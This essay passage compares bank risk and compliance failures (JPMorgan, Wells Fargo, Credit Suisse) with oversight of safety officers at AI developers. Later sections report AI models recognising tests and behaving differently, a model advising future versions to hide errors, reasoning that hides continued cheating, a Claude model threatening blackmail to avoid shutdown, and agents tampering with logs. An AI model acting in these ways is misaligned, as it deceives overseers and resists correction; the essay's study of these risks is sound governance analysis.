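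JPMorgan Chase paid about $920 million in penalties to four regulators over the London Whale loss. At least four senior managers left, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, lost half his pay, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $920 Million for London Whale Loss*. The FCA fined Achilles Macris, who ran the London office, £792,900 for not being open with the regulator.

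The SEC also sued two traders for concealing losses from JPMorgan's management, and prosecutors charged them with crimes. But prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 because they no longer trusted the testimony of their main witness, another trader, and the SEC dropped its case soon afterwards. The authorities could not make a case against the two traders even with recorded calls and a detailed admission by the bank.

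### Wells Fargo's sales scandal

Employees in Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, faced sales targets that many could not meet honestly. They opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission, and the bank paid regulators $185 million in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank's independent directors then investigated with a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

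The Community Bank had its own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who worked for the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt. The directors concluded that both women had resisted scrutiny from the rest of the company and withheld the number of employees dismissed for sales misconduct. In May 2015 a board committee heard of 230 dismissals. The directors learned from the 2016 settlement that there had been about 5,300.

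Central departments could have worked this out, since someone at head office had to process the dismissals. But the division had its own units for functions such as risk and audit. According to Mondaq's summary of the report, this made it harder for the central risk, legal, personnel, investigations and audit departments to see the size of the problem and escalate it.

Internal audit didn't help much either. According to Shared Assessments, a risk management industry group, it rated the division's risk control culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014, partly because risk management had high standing there, and "satisfactory" as late as March 2016. The auditors seem not to have checked whose interests the risk managers served.

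The report is weakened by the fact that the four directors who oversaw the investigation had reason to stress what others had hidden from them. As a California State Assembly background paper points out, they included the board's chair, its vice-chair and the head of its risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argues that the report failed at all three of its aims, including finding the root causes. However, the central claim that the division withheld information no longer depends on the directors' word, because Tolstedt later admitted part of it in court.

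Wells Fargo dismissed four current or former managers of the division, including Russ Anderson, in February 2017 and cancelled their bonuses and unvested shares, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Wells Fargo fires four executives during investigation* (2017). 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017) reports that the bank also took back more than $75 million from Tolstedt and the former chief executive, John Stumpf. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. In January 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and the former chief auditor to pay $7 million. Both could appeal.

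Tolstedt's crime was leaving the dismissal figures out of a memorandum. The training lead's summary in the invented case had a similar gap, but prosecutors could charge Tolstedt because her memorandum went to the OCC. As in the case of Macris at JPMorgan, the authorities punished a failure to inform the government. They had no comparable success in punishing failures to inform the bank's own controllers and directors.

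Employees who reported problems fared badly. In April 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo to rehire a Los Angeles manager and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank had dismissed him in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud. The law eventually protected him, but it took almost seven years, and by then the wider scandal was public.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang. It used banks' money to make very large bets on a small number of shares, and when those shares fell in March 2021, it could not pay the banks. Credit Suisse, one of those banks, lost about $5.5 billion. Its board commissioned a report from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted more than 80 interviews in three months.

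Credit Suisse's staff knew a great deal about Archegos. Bloomberg reported that the bank's systems identified the risks, but its hedge fund unit "systematically ignored" them. Archegos had exceeded its exposure limit many times over. Risk and business staff discussed asking Archegos for more collateral, the assets a client hands over as security, but let it put off the conversation. Days before Archegos collapsed, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to it.

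The investigators of Credit Suisse's Archegos loss found poor supervision in both the investment bank and the risk department, according to Moharkan's *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (2021). Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* describes a business that worried more about losing the client than about the client's risks, with two co-heads who each thought the other was in charge. Risk managers were not tough enough. Senior management did not know how much the bank had at stake until Archegos collapsed, according to Hetzner's *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (2021).

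Paul, Weiss found no fraud by the bank's employees. Archegos lied to its banks about its positions elsewhere, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Those lies make Credit Suisse's mistake easier to understand, but the breached limits were in the bank's own records and did not depend on anything Hwang said.

Afterwards the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. Its chief risk and compliance officer was among those who lost their jobs.

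### What failed in each case

| | JPMorgan | Wells Fargo | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules in force | Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls and executive certification; UK principles on care and openness with regulators | Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower protection; from 2014–15, federal rules giving the bank's central risk managers access to the board | UK Senior Managers Regime; American and Swiss rules on risk management |
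| Access | Reviewers and compliance staff held separate pieces | Central staff and directors lacked the full dismissal figures | Risk staff had enough to act; senior management did not |
| Honesty | Traders and their managers hid losses | The division withheld information | The client lied, but investigators found no fraud by staff |
| Authority | The valuation group was too weak to challenge traders | The division's risk officer worked for the person she had to challenge | Staff had limits they could have enforced |
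| Willingness to act | Senior management gave the $767 million difference too little weight | Central departments deferred to a profitable division | Staff let breaches continue for months |

The bottom two rows are hard to tell apart. A risk manager who has lost every argument with a profitable unit may stop objecting, and a later investigator will see someone unwilling to use their authority. A right to see records would have added little at Credit Suisse. It might have helped more to require staff to tell somebody senior whenever a client stayed above its limit for, say, two weeks, because tired or timid staff would then have had no choice.

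The American rules on risk officers' reporting lines to the board came late in the Wells Fargo scandal, and they concern risk managers for the whole bank. They would have made Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, independent of Tolstedt only if the bank had treated him as part of central risk management. An AI company could repeat this mistake by giving its head of safety a line to the board while the safety staff in each product team work for that team's manager.

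### Studies of risk officers

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tried to measure whether strong risk officers usually help, which case reports can't show. They used data on about 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index from facts such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was compared with other executives, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

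Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) that share returns and profitability held up better at banks whose CRO reported directly to the board than at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly not associated with better performance.

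A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017), followed 157 American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found instead that banks increased their use of new and risky derivatives after appointing a CRO. The paper suggests that many CROs saw their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, and that trading managers became less careful once somebody else was officially responsible for risk.

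None of these studies settles whether the CRO caused the result. A cautious board may appoint a powerful CRO and also avoid bad loans, in which case the bank might have done just as well without the CRO. Or a bank may hire a CRO because it plans to trade more derivatives, which would make the CRO look harmful. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the index before the crisis, so the 2008 losses cannot have caused the appointments, but this doesn't remove the effect of a cautious board. A better test would compare similar banks after a law forced only some of them to change their reporting lines.

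The measures are also rather crude. JPMorgan had a CRO and a board risk committee, and it came through the 2008 crisis better than most of its rivals. It would probably have scored well on an index like this shortly before the London Whale losses, which two people using a spreadsheet failed to catch. Still, the first two studies give some reason to think that an officer's seniority and line to the board matter more than whether the job exists, and the third gives reason for caution about officers whom the business regards as having taken over its responsibility for risk.

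There seems to be much less research on compliance officers. It would be harder to do, because a good chief compliance officer may find more violations than a bad one and so make the firm look worse.

### Studies of retaliation and whistleblower laws

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases that somebody outside management brought to light. In 82 per cent of the cases in which an employee was named, the employee allegedly was dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost significant responsibilities.

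The 82 per cent figure comes from employees' own allegations and covers only frauds that became public, so it leaves out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. It is therefore a poor estimate of what happens to a typical employee who raises a concern, though it probably gives a fair idea of the risk to someone who ends up exposing a large fraud.

Employees exposed 41 per cent of fraud cases in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. The likely reason is that healthcare companies often bill the government, and American law lets people who expose fraud against the government share in the money recovered. This suggests that many employees are unwilling to risk exposing fraud when legal protection is all they are offered.

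In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers whistleblowers awards as well as protection. The Act changed less for companies that already faced similar state laws. By comparing these companies with others, Berger and Lee estimated that the Act reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. This is stronger causal evidence than the bank studies offer, but it can't separate the effect of awards from that of protection, and AI law so far offers only protection.

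These studies cover employees in general and don't show how often companies retaliate against compliance or risk staff. Routine objections by such staff leave fewer public records than lawsuits do.

### Should regulators punish the officer?

The OCC accused Russ Anderson, a risk officer, of playing down the sales problem to its examiners. If the OCC was right, a rule protecting risk officers from being misled would not have addressed the main difficulty, which was that she was helping to keep information from everyone else.

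American regulators sometimes punish compliance officers. In 2015 the SEC's head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, said that it normally charges a chief compliance officer (CCO) in three situations: when the CCO took part in the misconduct, misled the SEC, or failed completely to carry out a clear responsibility. Only the third is controversial, because a regulator looking back at a disaster may see a complete failure by the CCO, while the CCO may blame a lack of staff.

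Two SEC settlements that year started much of the debate. Bartholomew Battista, the CCO of BlackRock Advisors, paid $60,000 after the firm failed to adopt policies on employees' outside business interests. Eugene Mason of SFX Financial Advisory paid $25,000 after missing thefts from clients by the firm's president. Daniel Gallagher, then an SEC commissioner, voted against both. He argued that the rules make the firm responsible for its compliance policies, and that punishing a CCO when those policies fail discourages other CCOs from taking charge of them.

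Penalties can be much larger for failures to stop money laundering. The US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million in 2014. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer firms.

Cases against chief compliance officers (CCOs) are uncommon. FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, reported that it brought about 440 disciplinary actions over poor supervision between 2018 and 2021. It charged a CCO in 28 of them, and in most of those the CCO was also the firm's chief executive or president. An officer who only does compliance therefore faces a fairly small risk of punishment by FINRA. But people choosing a career may not check how often officers are charged, and they can more easily remember a former colleague's $1 million fine.

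Critics of liability say that it drives good candidates away and gives those who remain a reason not to look for problems. The second point matters a great deal for access rights. Suppose an officer at an AI company gains the right to open every training log, and one of the logs later turns out to have recorded a harmful event. Without that right, the officer could have honestly said that nobody had shown them the log, but now someone will ask why they didn't read it. An officer worried about this might prefer narrower access, or ask for summaries and keep the emails as a record.

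A counterargument is that personal risk gives officers leverage. "I could lose my career if I sign this" is harder for a chief executive to dismiss than "I think this is unwise". The reluctance of some JPMorgan executives to sign certifications is modest evidence for this, because executives facing consequences for signing raised doubts they might otherwise have kept private. The bank still filed its results, so the leverage worked only on the executives' immediate superiors.

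Britain has tried holding senior managers in finance to a duty to take reasonable steps. An officer can meet such a duty by checking sensibly and recording why they chose those checks, even if they miss something. This is better than punishing officers for everything they could have discovered, which would make wide access to information dangerous for them, or only for what they knew, which would reward them for not looking.

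### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to most other financial firms. Regulators must approve the people who hold the most important jobs, including the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit at larger firms. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager only if it proves that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken. An early version of the law would have required managers to prove that they had taken those steps.

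The regime covers both the executives who run the business and the officers who check it. This leaves the risk officer less exposed than under a law aimed only at compliance staff, and it gives the head of trading a personal reason to answer the risk officer's questions. The conduct rule against misleading one's own firm, described earlier, is part of this regime.

Two cases show how regulators have used it. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, though he kept his job. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 after the bank moved its customers to a new computer system that then failed. Abarca had relied too much on somebody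 else's assurance and had not made sure that the bank checked properly whether its supplier was ready. His fine shows that the rule can penalise executives for failing to check.

In an evaluation the PRA published in December 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This support is notable because firms also complain about the paperwork, but they were assessing themselves for their own regulator. The regime also applied to all banks at once, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar British banks without it.

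The Archegos case is less encouraging. Credit Suisse had booked trades in London, where the regime applied. According to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, the PRA found that the bank's London executives had discharged their responsibilities by signing a service agreement with colleagues in the United States. The London executives held the responsibilities on paper, but the people who knew the client were in another country. A similar split could arise at a developer that trains a model in one office and approves it in another.

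In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's overall burden, mainly by requiring advance approval for fewer jobs and by taking the certification rules for less senior staff out of legislation so that regulators could simplify them. The FCA and PRA proposed smaller changes, including more time to seek approval when a manager leaves unexpectedly, and planned to finalise them in mid-2026.

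Much of this would save paperwork without affecting anyone's honesty. Advance approval of a head of risk or compliance is different, because a regulator who interviews the candidate can ask whether the firm has given them enough staff and authority. A firm that expects the question may make sure of both before the interview.

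## Where the financial model does not carry over to AI

A British regulator interviewing a bank's proposed head of risk can ask specific questions about staff, reports and systems, because banks have kept much the same records for decades. Nobody yet has a standard list of questions for a safety officer at an AI company, which is one reason to doubt that rules from finance would work at a frontier developer. Most such doubts have at least a partial answer. The hardest to answer is that an AI model may mislead the people testing it, which a loan or a derivative cannot do.

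### Informal knowledge

A financial trade leaves a confirmation, a ledger entry and a matching record at another firm. Knowledge about an AI model is often recorded less systematically. A researcher might try some unusual prompts, see something worrying and only mention it to a colleague. A right to see company records would not help a safety officer learn about a finding that nobody wrote down.

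Even the written evidence can be weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to assess the dangers of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its question framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff later estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence too.

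Financial controls aren't always orderly either. JPMorgan's two-person control group relied on prices copied by hand. In one respect an AI developer is better placed than a bank, because its computers can automatically record every training run, test and action by an agent. The main thing missing from these records is how people interpret them. The right to approach any colleague, which insurers' control staff have, may therefore be more useful at an AI company than at an insurer. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it obtained extra evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review were revised several times as a result.

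Bank regulators don't have a ready-made standard that could be applied to AI. The newsletter post *The Diligence Wall* reports that in April 2026 three American agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, but left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Disagreement about which results matter

Financial firms can usually use money to measure how serious an error is. JPMorgan's reviewers disagreed about the size of a correction, but both their figures were obviously much bigger than the control group's. AI evaluations have no common unit, so it's not obvious whether an officer should worry more about a model that completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks or one that tried once to leave its test environment.

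Experts also disagree about whether some results mean anything. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly do things their developers don't want. The institute complained that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, researchers at Anthropic gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. One Claude model threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended such demonstrations as a way to teach people what the risks look like. An officer who received this result could reasonably find it either alarming or contrived.

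Skilled people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. METR had access to non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February report and still thought that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that the argument left out the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with human researchers still in charge. That estimate makes the objection look sensible in hindsight, although the February report covered only earlier, weaker models.

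The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable depends on where the company will use the model and on the wider risk landscape. This is reasonable, but it would let the training lead in the invented case argue that the discarded run did not matter in context. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found the same difficulty in SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which both largely let the company decide which changes to a model are material.

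A rule can avoid some of this problem by attaching duties to events, such as the duty to tell the officer about any outside connection. Kwon and Casper discuss two kinds of trigger for a new assessment. A functional trigger depends on what the model does, such as reaching sensitive infrastructure or doing work the company relies on. A mechanical trigger depends on something easy to count, such as the total computing power used to run the model. Functional triggers follow the risk more closely, but a regulator has to trust the company's description of how it uses the model. An internal officer with access to the systems could check that description, so functional triggers probably suit the officer better than the regulator.

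### No examiner behind the officer

When a bank's risk officer asks for a file, colleagues know that a government examiner may ask for it next. Teams of examiners work full-time at large American banks, and their agencies can restrict a bank's business or, in extreme cases, close it. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance, and the limit lasted seven years. Frontier AI developers in the United States hold no comparable licence that a regulator could revoke.

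No government agency can yet block or withdraw dangerous AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one, along with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, and used aviation safety as the example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Any new regulator would also have trouble finding out what to examine. Customers and outside researchers soon notice problems in a public model, but they cannot observe one used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that even if regulators have the power to demand code or test data, they cannot use that power on a model they do not know about. New York will require large developers to register but not to list their internal models. In Europe, a developer has to send its detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market.

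Examiners have limited effectiveness. They were working inside Wells Fargo while its sales scandal grew, and they depended on what the bank told them. They may be most useful to an internal officer because lying to them is a serious crime that prosecutors have successfully punished.

AI companies face some public enforcement. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The prospect of a lawsuit could help an officer persuade a cautious chief executive. But a lawsuit comes months or years after a decision, while a resident examiner can ask about it the same week.

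### Legitimate secrets

An AI company has good reasons to limit who can open its files. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model anywhere, and the company can't get it back. Research methods are also valuable and can be dangerous. Anthropic removed from METR's November report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving the faster progress would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to speed up. He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check.

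These are much stronger reasons to withhold the information from the public and rivals than from a safety officer, who is an employee with the same duty of confidentiality as the researchers. METR's staff saw evidence that readers of their report could not. A company that gives outsiders this access will struggle to explain why it denies the same access to its own safety officer.

Some internal restrictions on access are still sensible. Every extra account that can open the weights is another that an attacker could steal, and an officer rarely needs to copy a model to judge whether it is safe. Restricting access is harder to justify when a secret is also evidence of a safety problem. A new training technique might be both the company's main advantage over competitors and the reason a model has started hiding its mistakes. An officer who can see the model's behaviour but not the technique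 may approve a fix that doesn't address the cause.

### Development that outruns reports

Periodic reports, such as SB 53's quarterly summaries and Anthropic's Risk Reports, can fall behind the work they describe. Three unreleased models described by METR finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If reports came out every six months, all three models could come into use between two reports.

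A single model can also change. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little every day in February and connects to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The company may also have split it into several versions for different teams and tested only one of them.

Gomez and colleagues add that different kinds of assurance go out of date at different speeds. Tests of a model's behaviour lose value fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get round its safeguards. Checks on logging and access controls stay valid longer, and checks on approval powers stay valid longest, because companies seldom reorganise those powers. An officer with limited time could therefore check approval powers once a year but would need fresh test results for each decision.

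Banks have the same problem in a more extreme form, since a trading desk can change its position thousands of times a day. They control it by setting limits, measuring positions daily and alerting someone when a limit is broken, rather than relying on quarterly reports. Credit Suisse's staff received these alerts in the Archegos case, although they ignored them.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes that companies write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would make the case that the model is safe to use, in a single format that satisfies California, New York and the EU. To save effort, it would generally cover only the most capable or highest-risk model. Figures on the threat from the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.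 According to the paper, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement, which would be long enough for a model to do much of its internal work before anyone outside knew about it.

This schedule fits development better than quarterly reporting does. But somebody still has to decide that a model is "substantially" riskier, and gradual changes could again go unreported. To catch these, a company could also require a new report after a set amount of further training, even if nobody thinks the model has changed.

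### Models that mislead their testers

An AI model might behave well during a test because it has recognised the test, then behave differently in ordinary use, whereas a mortgage does not change when an examiner opens the file. Research by Apollo and OpenAI in 2025 found that models may act differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has also reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, began leaving notes for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user.

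Officers and automated monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this has become less dependable. The research by Apollo and OpenAI found hard-to-interpret wording in some models' reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a related problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalised a model during training whenever it wrote that it intended to cheat on a task. The model often continued to cheat but stopped writing about it, so an officer who read its reasoning afterwards would have been falsely reassured.

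None of this proves that a particular model is deceiving its developer, and a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as critics of the blackmail study argue. But a good score is now harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or may have recognised the test.

Suppose the training lead in the invented case is honest and gives the officer every record, including the discarded run, and the new model passes all its tests. The officer now has all the information the company has, but could still be wrong about how the model will behave as a coding agent.

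Rules against concealment apply to people, so they don't help when a model recognises a safety test and behaves differently during it. A model has no legal personality, so no court can fine it or find that it acted knowingly. If the lead passes on the results in good faith and no other employee knows they are misleading, a court has no employee's knowledge to attribute to the company. The closest parallel may be Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. American prosecutors could pursue the people responsible because they had designed the software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

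A law that made the company liable for misleading test results regardless of fault would give it a reason to build better tests. It might also discourage staff from looking for signs that an old result was wrong, because finding them would expose the company to a penalty.

SB 53 treats some deception by a model as a critical safety incident, but a company can report only the deception it notices.

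People can still break an anti-deception rule if they know the model may be recognising its tests and leave that out. If a team lead saw the model write "this is probably a test" in a third of its transcripts but sent the officer only the pass rate, the summary would be a half-truth. A company could require every safety score to come with an estimate of how often the model seemed to recognise the test. The officer should also be able to compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested.

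### Research by AI agents

Access and honesty rules mostly depend on some person knowing what happened, which is becoming less reliable as models do more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. METR similarly concluded from its investigation that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

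People have trouble keeping up with the amount of work AI produces. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Human review of that code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A manager who signs a summary of a project may have read only a small part of the work behind it.

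In the invented case, an agent might have run the failed experiment overnight, recorded "network fault, fixed" and started again. The lead would learn about it only by reading the log. If the officer asked whether there were other runs, a lead who had not read the log could truthfully answer "not that I know of", even in a signed statement, and the officer would still not learn about the failed run.

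This makes logs more important than managers' testimony for this kind of work. The incidents at OpenAI showed that agents must not be able to alter the log. An agent's account of its own work should count as a claim to check, much like the lead's summary.

### Automatic logs and standing access

Kwon and Casper describe a continuous logging rule under which companies would keep auditable records of changes to their systems, evaluations and incidents. Such logs help when knowledge is informal, agents do the research or development moves fast, because nobody has to remember to write a report. The costs include storage, security and staff who can interpret the records. A complete log of a company's research would also be an attractive target for spies.

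The logs are too large for people to read, so companies search them with AI monitors, which can also miss things. METR recently helped OpenAI stress-test one of these monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment. OpenAI's experience since July shows that monitoring can catch an escape within minutes. Anthropic's plan for a central log of all critical development activity is more ambitious, but there seems to be no public account of how well it works.

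Standing read access to these records would free the officer from relying on selective summaries and save days when a decision is urgent. It would also add a security risk and expose the officer to blame for anything they didn't read.

Companies have tried giving outsiders similar access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This shows that such access is technically possible, although one month of access is much easier to supervise than a permanent right to it.

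### A register of discarded tests

A company could require staff to enter every safety test in a register before running it, then record the result or the reason they stopped. Nobody would have to decide whether a failed test was important enough to mention, and anyone reading the register could see which results were missing.

In a 2015 paper, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the trials published before 2000, when advance registration became a requirement, 57 per cent showed a significant benefit, compared with 8 per cent of later ones. Other things may have changed too, but a likely explanation is that researchers could no longer choose their most flattering measure after seeing the results.

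AI researchers test models far more often and more casually than doctors run trials. Requiring them to register every informal test would waste their time and might stop them from experimenting. A better rule would cover planned safety evaluations and any training run above a certain size, with software making the entries. Researchers could choose whether to add informal findings. No frontier developer seems to have published a rule like this.

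### Signed statements and graded clearance

A signed statement that a summary is complete addresses selective reporting and takes almost no effort, but people may sign it without checking. It would be more useful if the signer also recorded what they had searched and when, because someone who never looked could still write "I know of no other stopped run". When agents do the research, most of the statement's value comes from this search record.

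METR already publishes something close to a completeness statement. In its early 2026 report, METR states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR had read the removed material, so it could vouch for this. But it could not vouch for information the companies never showed it, which an officer's completeness statement would need to cover.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the findings. An officer could similarly ask a training lead to sign an attestation and record any refusal in the approval file, where directors would see it.

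Gomez and colleagues proposed graded clearance for internal auditors, which addresses the concern about secrets. Anthropic now uses a form of it for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third have access much like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

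A drawback of tiered access is that somebody has to decide who belongs in which tier. If the research team decides, it can put an inconvenient file one level above the safety officer's clearance. An officer who approves models should start in the top tier, and the board should approve a short list of any exceptions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but are employed by an outside organisation. They are AI's closest equivalent to resident bank examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic made this comparison itself and admitted it was imperfect. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced four such arrangements on 16 November.

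| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without a company veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for agreed questions and periods | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
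| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of the run and its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests done after the main training | Selected models, the tests and their results | Nothing about models used only internally |
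| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Training runs, through its own analysis tools | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators at OpenAI have much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

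OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would make it hard for an engineer to mention the discarded run discreetly. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague.

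OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the company said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. He worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, accused OpenAI of quietly walking back Altman's promise.

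These arrangements also create burdens and risks for companies. Evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, so the precautions under discussion in October included having employees watch them work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Having an employee in the room would protect the secrets, but few engineers would criticise their manager to an evaluator while another employee watched.

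Staffing is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of examiners, while METR has six people at Anthropic. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell sells security services, but the difference in staffing is hard to dispute.

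The larger difference from banking is that AI companies choose their own evaluators, and nothing in the published terms lets those evaluators stop a training run or a release. They can publish, which gives executives a reason to listen, and a safety officer who has lost an argument inside the company might find them useful allies.

In the invented case, METR's team at Anthropic could probably find the discarded run in the company's training records, if one of the six had time to look. At OpenAI, Apollo would find it only if the run involved a model and period that the company had agreed to include. The published terms don't require either team to tell the company's safety officer what it found before the officer approves the model.
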